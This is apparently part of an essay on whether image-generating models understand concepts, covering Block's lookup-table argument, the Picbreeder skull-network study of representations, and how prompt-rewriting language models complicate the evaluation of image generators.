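Block's example is a machine for typed conversation. The number of conversations two people can type in an hour is enormous but finite, so in principle a team of programmers could list every one in which the second party's replies are sensible. The machine stores this list. When someone types a sentence, it finds the conversations that begin that way, picks one and prints the next line. It repeats the search with everything typed so far. The machine would reply sensibly to anything, but Block concludes that it has "the intelligence of a toaster", since the programmers thought of every reply in advance.

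He compares this with a man who plays chess against two grandmasters at once by copying each one's moves to the other board. The grandmasters are in effect playing each other, so the two brilliant games are no evidence of the man's own skill.

Block allows that machines could be intelligent without thinking as we do, just as Martians with very different mental processes could be. He holds that a few kinds of processing, such as pure lookup, rule out intelligence, but admits that he can't say exactly what richer processing intelligence requires. A later paper with nearly the same title, *Behaviorism and psychologism*, replies that the nature of the lookup machine's linguistic behaviour, rather than its inner process, shows that it lacks intelligence.

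A version of Block's machine for pictures would store a suitable picture for every prompt below a certain length. If Block is right, it could produce perfect pictures without understanding, which refutes the idea that understanding simply consists in good behaviour. This does much less to show that good behaviour is poor evidence in practice, because no real model has room for such a table. Simpler shortcuts are the more serious worry. For example, the ideal denoiser for a world of two pictures needs only one stored template.

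### Two networks that draw the same skull

*Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) gives a real example of two networks that produce matching output through different processing. One comes from Picbreeder, a website where people bred pictures. Each visitor chose favourites from 15 pictures, and the program altered the small networks that had drawn those favourites to make the next generation. After many generations, this produced a network that draws a skull.

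The network takes a pixel's horizontal and vertical coordinates and its distance from the centre, and returns the pixel's colour. Running it on every pixel gives the picture. Kumar and colleagues converted it into a standard layered network that does the same computation. They then trained a second network with the same layout, starting from random weights, until it drew an effectively identical skull. They trained it by gradient descent, the usual method of adjusting weights in small steps to reduce errors.

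Because each network's only input is a position, the researchers could draw what each hidden neuron does across the whole image. In the evolved network, the patterns become symmetrical in an early layer and mostly stay that way. Separate neurons correspond to the outline, eyes, nose and mouth. In the trained network, the patterns are an irregular patchwork, and the two sides don't match until the final layer.

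The researchers then varied one weight at a time. In the evolved network, changing some weights moved the mouth up or down or made the skull wink, while the image remained a skull. In the trained network, changing any weight produced meaningless distortions that usually broke the symmetry. The researchers selected the published examples, but they also released the full set.

A much smaller example shows why this happens. Suppose the brightness at horizontal position x should be x². One network computes w · x² everywhere, with w = 1. Another computes a · x² on the left and b · x² on the right, with separate weights that it has learned to set to a = 1 and b = 1.

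| Change | Brightness at x = −0.5 | Brightness at x = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| None, either network | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| w rises to 1.2 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| a rises to 1.2 | 0.30 | 0.25 |

Before the change, both networks draw the same symmetrical skull. Afterwards, only the evolved network still draws a symmetrical one, because it uses a single rule for both sides. Kumar and colleagues call this organisation a unified factored representation, and the other network's patchwork a fractured entangled one. They say the evolved network knows the skull is symmetrical, in the sense that it stores the pattern once and reuses it. They consider this closer to understanding multiplication than to memorising the answers.

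*Towards Error-Centric Intelligence II* (2025) describes the general case, in which two representations can agree on everything one observes but disagree once someone intervenes. The difference also has practical effects. *Unified Factored Representations Resist Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) reports that networks organised like the evolved ones are better at retaining what they have learned when they learn something new. No one could have predicted this from the original skull images alone.

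### Why the skull networks are not diffusion models

Each skull network draws one picture. It has no prompt and no noise to remove, and it never has to draw the skull from another angle. Kumar and colleagues stress that the picture is an analogy for everything a large model might do, rather than for one of its outputs.

The analogy is weakest in how the networks are trained. A network that only has to match one skull gains nothing from finding the symmetry if it can learn the two halves separately. A diffusion model has to remove noise from many faces in many positions, so a rule that works for all of them might reduce its errors. Kumar and colleagues raise this possibility and suggest training on two skulls, then four, then many more, but they leave the experiment for later.

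The cause of the disorder is also uncertain. In the evolved network's ancestry, symmetry appeared long before anything like a skull, so later generations could build on it. Kumar and colleagues cite earlier work in which evolving networks directly toward a target picture made them more bloated, so the fixed target may matter more than gradient descent itself. *Compositionality Emerges in a Narrow Depth-Connectivity Regime* (2026) finds that gradient descent can reach well-organised solutions, but only within a narrow range of network depths and connection patterns.

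The skulls therefore prove that systems with matching output can have very different internals, but they don't show how common this is in large models. For evidence on that, Kumar and colleagues asked GPT-4o for an ape holding up a hand with an extra thumb, and all three pictures were wrong. When they replaced "ape" with "man", every picture was right. They take this as a hint that the system has no general procedure for adding a thumb.

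That may be right, but three pictures of each kind is a very small sample, and the system might simply draw apes' hands badly. It would help to know how often it draws an ordinary ape's hand correctly, and whether it can add an extra finger to a raccoon's paw. The test also relies on inferring internal organisation from output, which the skull example showed is risky. The inference is somewhat safer in this direction, since a single rule for thumbs should work on both hands unless something else interferes.

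### Whether image models represent space

The same disagreement arises over whether image models represent three-dimensional scenes. Sceptics expect a network to learn, at best, a large collection of tricks for flat pictures. Others reply that people can read depth from Stable Diffusion's activations, and that a network of limited size would do better to learn rules of geometry than to store every possible view. Some of them suspect that the model builds something like a scene internally and then renders it as a picture.

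The depth intervention is evidence that the model uses information about relative distance, but not that it builds and renders a complete scene. The argument from limited size is reasonable but not decisive, because in the skull example gradient descent did not find a compact solution that existed for exactly the same network layout. Variety in the training pictures may push large models towards general rules, but researchers have to check this separately for each property.

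Researchers could also use pictures to test this, by asking for the same room from several viewpoints and measuring whether the furniture, shadows and reflections fit a single layout. Consistent results across unusual rooms would be evidence against the idea that the model relies on a collection of unrelated tricks. Inconsistent results would be harder to interpret, because the model might represent the space in each picture well but have no way to keep the room the same from one run to the next.

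### Internal evidence needs interpretation too

Access to the weights does not by itself settle these disputes. One objection to the skull study is that the trained network's neurons may look disorderly only because each one mixes several orderly patterns. For example, if one neuron computes s + r and another computes s − r, where s is a symmetrical outline and r is a patch on one side, neither neuron looks symmetrical, but adding them gives 2s, which is symmetrical.

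Kumar and colleagues tested this objection by looking for better-organised combinations of the neurons. They also changed the weights in random directions, a test that doesn't depend on how activity is divided among neurons. The trained network still looked disorderly, and the evolved one still gave meaningful variations. The objection is therefore less likely to be correct, but these tests don't rule out every other way of combining the neurons.

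Someone also has to decide that a neuron stands for the mouth, or that a distortion is meaningless, and here they decide by looking at pictures. Measuring how far the two halves of each altered skull differ would make the comparison depend less on judgement, but it would still be a measurement of images. The advantage of changing the weights is that it produces pictures that no input would have produced.

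Even if everyone agreed on how the networks work, they could still disagree about whether the networks understand concepts, because participants in this debate use "understanding" for different things. Conwell and Ullman admit that it is hard to say what criterion would show that DALL-E 2 understands a relation. They compared agreement with thresholds of 0%, 25% and 50%. All 15 relations were significantly above 0%, three were above 25% and none was above 50%, but the data don't determine which threshold is right.

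| What "understanding" means | What pictures can contribute |
|---|---|
| Having the right abilities (Dummett) | They can establish the ability to draw what a text describes, but other abilities need other tests |
| Applying a relation whatever the objects (Conwell and Ullman) | They can refute it, and success on many unusual pairs can support it |
| Having knowledge one can reason with and act on (Marcus) | They test one use of the knowledge, and a failure may come from the drawing |
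| Reusing one internal rule where it applies (Kumar and colleagues) | They can suggest it, but showing it requires changing the network |
| Producing good behaviour by rich enough processing (Block) | They can make pure lookup implausible, but nobody has specified what is rich enough |

Someone who says that a model understands "on" should therefore first say which of these they mean. For the second, testing several hundred random pairs of objects with careful human judges would provide much of the evidence needed. For the fourth, even perfect pictures would leave the question open. *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation* (2024) distinguishes knowledge from behaviour, as Firestone does, and defines competence as the internal knowledge behind a capacity. Researchers who adopt that definition can use pictures as evidence for competence but can't equate the two.

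### When a language model rewrites the prompt

In many current products, a language model may rewrite the prompt or plan the picture before the image generator starts, a difficulty Marcus did not face with Stable Diffusion in 2022. Fu and colleagues report that GPT-4 sometimes revises prompts automatically before DALL-E 3 generates an image. They told the system to use their exact words, compared the final prompt with the original, and tried again whenever the two differed. Without that check, some of the improvement over DALL-E 2 might have come from GPT-4's wording.

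Marcus requested a white bike with the parts you push with your feet in orange. A language model could rewrite this as "a white bicycle with orange pedals" before passing it to the image generator. A correct picture would then show that the product as a whole can connect pedals with feet, but not that the image generator can, because it would have received only the name of a part and a colour.

Researchers who control both the language model that rewrites the request and the image generator can separate their contributions. Suppose the generator succeeds 10% of the time with the original request and 80% with the rewritten one. Most of the success then depends on the rewriting, and the generator contributes the ability to draw orange pedals. Researchers could also have a person write the second prompt. If that worked equally well, the language model's knowledge of bicycles would explain the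 gain, rather than special phrasing that suits the generator.

When a system combines an image generator with a language model that plans, a high score doesn't show that the generator itself has the knowledge being tested. *GenAgent* (2026) describes a language-model agent that uses a separate image generator as a tool. With Qwen-Image as the tool, the agent scored 0.725 on GenEval++, which tests instruction following, and 0.72 on WISE, which tests knowledge of the world. GPT-4o scored 0.739 and 0.80. The system in *RS-Gen* also searches for information before it draws, so a correct detail may come from a web page.

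The cause of a failure is just as hard to identify. Li, Zhang and Cui (2025), in *Have we unified image generation and understanding yet?*, told GPT-4o to add 3 to every number they mentioned. In the chat, it correctly turned 2 into 5, but when they asked for a picture of 2 dolphins, it drew two. It also did not follow an instruction to treat "left" as "right". These few examples don't establish a failure rate, but the dolphin example is informative because the same product had just applied the rule correctly in words.

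The rule may never have reached the image generator, or the generator may have received "five dolphins" and drawn the wrong number. A record of what the language model passed on would show which happened. Testers could also ask directly for five dolphins. If the pictures usually had five, the system could draw the right number, so the failure must have come from applying the rule or passing on the result.
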